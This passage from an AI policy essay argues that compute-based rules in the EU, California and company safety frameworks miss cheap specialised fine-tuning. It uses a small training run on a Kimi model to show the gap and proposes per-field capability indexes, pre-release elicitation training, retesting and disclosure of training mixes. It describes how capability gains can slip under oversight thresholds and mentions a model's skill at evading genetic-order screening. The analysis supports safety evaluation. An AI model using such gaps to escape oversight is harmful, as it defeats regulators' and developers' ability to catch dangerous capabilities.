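Surge AI's coding study gives a sense of how little compute such training can need. Mehta and colleagues used 64 Nvidia H200 chips to train Kimi K2.7 Code. Suppose the run lasted two weeks, or 1,209,600 seconds, and the chips averaged 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Commission's hardware formula multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved:

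64 × 1,209,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations

For the original model, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Only active parameters count here, because the others do no work on a given token. Moonshot AI's reported figures for the first Kimi K2 are 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

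If Kimi K2.7 Code took as much compute to train as the first Kimi K2, Surge's run used about 1% of that amount. Surge would have to run the same 64 chips for about 64 weeks to reach one third of it. Moonshot has probably trained the newer model further, which would make Surge's share even smaller. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 still rose by 14.6 points, although the "before" score came from a public leaderboard.

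Two weeks is an assumption, and probably an overestimate. The training had 108 rounds of 128 attempts, with at most 262,144 tokens per attempt. Updating the model on the maximum number of tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.02% of the original compute. This second estimate leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts and the extra compute needed to handle long texts, so the true figure is higher. But the guidelines may also leave out generation, because for a model without systemic risk they count only operations that contribute directly to changing its parameters.

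A different threshold applies if a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²². Assuming Surge's run lasted two weeks, another 26 hours would have taken it over this threshold. The same training could therefore be just under the threshold or 30 times below it, depending on whether the original developer had published a few basic figures.

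Even crossing the limit would not have required Surge to run safety tests. If Surge had put the model on the EU market, it would have had to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, all covering only its own modification. It would have had to test for systemic risk only if Kimi K2.7 Code already counted as a systemic-risk model. That model's training compute is estimated at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and 3% of California's threshold.

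Surge trained the model on ordinary software tasks, so the example isn't evidence of danger. But a company could use the same amount of compute to train a model on hacking tasks, and the compute rules would treat the two runs identically.

### Rules that depend on capability

Defenders of current rules can reply that computing power is only a first filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover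 or €15 million.

These powers could reach a specialised model, but someone has to suspect the model first. The comparison with "the most advanced models" is also open to dispute when a model leads in one field and is mediocre in the rest. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk with benchmark results. If most of the chosen benchmarks are general, a specialised model would look unremarkable. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and strongly advises it to describe its data selection, training methods and expected tool use. A careful official could spot specialised training from those details.

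The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets no minimum amount of compute for testing. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, including small updates with unexpectedly large gains. The three fields it tracks are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A modest training run that greatly improved a model's hacking ability should therefore lead to testing, provided somebody at OpenAI expects or notices the improvement.

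Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of all its models. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must also publish a discussion of how the model changes the risk assessment. That phrase could cover a large gain in one field, but staff who judged capability mainly by a general score might not apply it that way.

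Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence for testing capability directly, because Anthropic's own tests revealed the model's hacking skill before any public release. Anthropic limited access to the model, but a footnote in the system card says that this decision did not come from the policy's requirements. The card assesses four threats under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and automated research. It covers hacking in a separate chapter. Anthropic reacted to a specialised skill that its formal thresholds did not cover, and another company might have made a different choice.

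Company policies also cover only the company's own models. Neither policy would apply to Surge's changes to a Moonshot model:

| Rule | What triggers it | Would it cover Surge's run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations in total | No, at about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU, designation | Capabilities or impact like those of the most advanced models | Only if the Commission chose to act |
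| EU, modified models | More than a third of the original compute | No, at about 1% |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in total | No |
| Anthropic's policy | A "significantly more capable" Anthropic model | No |
| OpenAI's framework | A plausible chance that an OpenAI model reaches a threshold | No |

### When the warning sign is a general trend

Anthropic also uses a general index to judge a specific danger. Its policy sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research, because they could speed up the development of their successors. A model would cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace.

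Anthropic used to rule this out with fixed research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't do the real work. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, so the tasks can no longer rule it out. Anthropic added a check based on the trend in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The check divides the recent slope of its best models' scores by the earlier slope. If the ratio is about 1, overall progress has not accelerated, and Anthropic concludes that AI cannot be accelerating it. If the ratio is higher, Anthropic investigates the cause.

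This reasoning works best when gains are spread across fields. Suppose that models appear at regular intervals and each gains 3 points over the last one. A new model gains the usual 3 points in every field and another 30 points in hacking alone. If the index behaved like a weighted average of the fields, the result would depend on how much weight hacking had:

| Weight of hacking | Gain in the index | Apparent pace compared with before |
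|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 points | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 6 points | 2 times |
| 30% | 12 points | 4 times |

With a weight of 10%, progress appears to have doubled even though only hacking has improved. With a weight of 1%, the jump almost disappears. The second error would be more serious if the improved skill were one that speeds up AI research, such as writing faster code for graphics processors, because the index could stay close to its old trend while that skill accelerated the company's work.

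The real index is not a simple average, which may make the problem worse. Few of Anthropic's benchmarks were still hard for Mythos Preview, and those few largely determined its score. If they came mostly from one or two fields, a gain in those fields would have an outsized effect on the index.

Anthropic says that the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty, and that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down the model's strengths. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and also tried removing whole families of tests. In the system card, Anthropic describes the slope ratio as relatively stable but says elsewhere that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with such changes. Publishing the ratio with all coding tests removed, then with all cyber tests removed, would let readers see which field produced the bend.

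Besides the index, Anthropic uses a survey in which its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this raises the overall pace of progress by less than a factor of two, because experiments also need computing power. It also considered whether a narrow skill could speed up research dramatically without replacing most researchers, and judged this unlikely by default. The skill would have to be extreme, and Anthropic expects that its staff would notice it in their daily work.

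That expectation is reasonable for a company whose engineers use the model every day, but outsiders can't check it, and narrow skills can be hard to judge. One of the fixed research tasks was to speed up a program for graphics processors. Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster, above the 300 times that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, made it 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. On this task, changing the older model's harness increased the speedup more than switching to the newer model did.

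### A separate score for each risky field

The easiest remedy is to use a separate index for each risky field instead of relying on one number. These indexes can reuse existing benchmark results, so they take little extra work once the tests exist. The best evidence for this approach is Epoch AI's cyber-only index, which showed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

Building good tests is the expensive part, because they have to be hard enough for the best models, and tests in dangerous fields often need experts to write and mark them. For biology, Anthropic used a test from the company Dyno in which the model analyses measurements of RNA sequences and designs better ones. People from the US labour market for machine learning in biology had also taken it, and the material was unpublished, so a model could not have memorised it. Mythos Preview scored higher than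 three quarters of the human participants on both parts but did not beat the best of them.

A score for a whole field can also hide differences within it. Mythos Preview did well on Anthropic's automated tests of knowledge relevant to known biological weapons, but it did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at evading the screening of orders for genetic material. An average of all the biology tests would hide that decline, or a sudden rise in the same skill in a later model. Evaluators should therefore report the separate results along with the index, especially for any step essential to an attack.

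### Training a model to find its ceiling

An evaluator can also train the model in a dangerous field before release and measure how capable it becomes. OpenAI researchers did this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train the model on biology tasks with web browsing, and on hacking puzzles in a coding environment. Even after this training, it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

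Surge's coding study shows why the method matters, though it was not a safety test. A standard test of the original Kimi model would have suggested that it could solve almost none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3, but after one pass through 1,700 training tasks, it solved about one in eight of the benchmark's tasks. If a dangerous skill improved in the same way, a test of the released model would badly understate what a buyer with a modest budget could achieve with further training.

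The same study's two weeks on 64 chips come to 21,504 chip-hours, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Good training tasks would cost more. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report, 1,700 tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. A leading developer could afford that, but it would be a heavy cost for a university group or a small start-up. A company that already has cyber or biology tests could turn some of them into training tasks.

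This training gives only a lower bound on the model's potential. Weak results may mean the model has little hidden ability or the training tasks were poor. A skill just beyond the model's reach can look absent if no training attempt succeeds. The test also produces a more dangerous model, which the developer has to protect from theft.

The case for this test is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. Outsiders can train a closed model only if the company offers fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. But the developer will probably keep training it. If the test shows that more training could make the model very good at hacking, the developer would know that its next round of coding practice might do so by accident.

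Anthropic's published biology tests use a method that takes fewer resources. The company tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and adjusts the prompts after studying failures. This prevents refusals from hiding a skill the model already has, but it doesn't measure how much that skill would improve with further training.

### Profiles of what a task demands

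ADeLe profiles the abilities that each question demands, so evaluators learn about the tests as well as the model. If a new benchmark requires much more knowledge than its creators intended, a higher score may not mean better reasoning.

Many benchmarks seem to have this problem. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those their questions required. The highest validity score was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. These scores depend on the team's own list of abilities and its reading of what each benchmark was meant to test, so they are better treated as a warning than as exact measurements.

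A profile might also reveal specialised training. The method predicts success from a question's demands, so it should predict similar results on a coding task and a legal task that demand the same levels of the same abilities. If a model did far better than predicted on the coding task alone, heavy practice in coding would be a natural explanation. The evaluator could then test for related skills, such as building exploits.

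Nobody has shown that this works for agents. The team developed the first version before March 2025 and tested it on models that mostly answered single questions. It acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and asks other researchers to help build newer versions. Rating the questions should take little effort because the ratings can follow a written rubric, but a long agent task might demand different abilities at every step. For now, profiles can help evaluators choose and interpret tests, but the evidence is too limited to use them as a legal trigger.

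### Retesting after training

Most of the remedies above fail if evaluators test the wrong version, as happened in some early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. A developer should therefore repeat its tests after each major stage of training, including those in which the model uses tools, because chat tests can miss a loss of refusals.

Anthropic already does some of this. It ran automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score. Work with human experts took longer, so the company did it on one earlier snapshot, after automated tests suggested that the snapshot's relevant skills were comparable to the final model's. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if the automated tests detect any important change. They could miss an improvement between the two versions in a specialised skill that only an expert would recognise.

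A practical compromise is to run automated tests in every risky field after each major training run and call in experts when a score rises unexpectedly. The automated tests cost little compared with training, though long agent tasks take days to run. Outside testers who examined an early snapshot's research ability had far too little time, which limited how many experiments the model could run. If a rule required retesting without allowing enough time, the results would be reassuring but unreliable.

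Compute is a poor guide to when a model needs retesting. Surge's run used perhaps 1% of the compute of the original training, yet it clearly changed what the model could do. Better triggers would be any reinforcement learning in a new field, or any run after which the model's score in a field departs from the trend for that field. Developers could apply both without waiting for the law to change.

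Retesting should also start before release. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. The EU's duty to assess risks throughout a model's life could support such checks, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or those that the Commission designates.

### Telling evaluators what the model practised

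Disclosing what a model was trained on would make every other remedy more efficient. A developer already knows which environments it used and how much computing power each took, so it could publish the share of reinforcement learning spent on coding, web search, office work, security and biology, much as Xiaomi published its task counts. Evaluators would then know where to look for unexpected strength and which skills the model had hardly practised.

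EU law already requires part of this. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on training and testing for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of the training content. Models with free and open licences are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose a systemic risk. Officials could learn a good deal about post-training by requesting the documentation, but independent researchers see only the summary.

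Companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy, since competitors could use a list of environments to decide where to invest. Giving the breakdown to a regulator or a contracted evaluator in confidence would avoid most of that risk. It would also have resolved much of the dispute about where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from.

No experiment has shown that evaluators find more of a model's dangerous skills when they know what it practised, although this would be easy to test. Two teams could test the same model for a week, with only one given the breakdown of what the model practised. The categories would need to be chosen carefully, because a company could list repairing a security flaw under "coding". It would be more useful to ask how many tasks rewarded the model for finding a vulnerability or making an exploit work.
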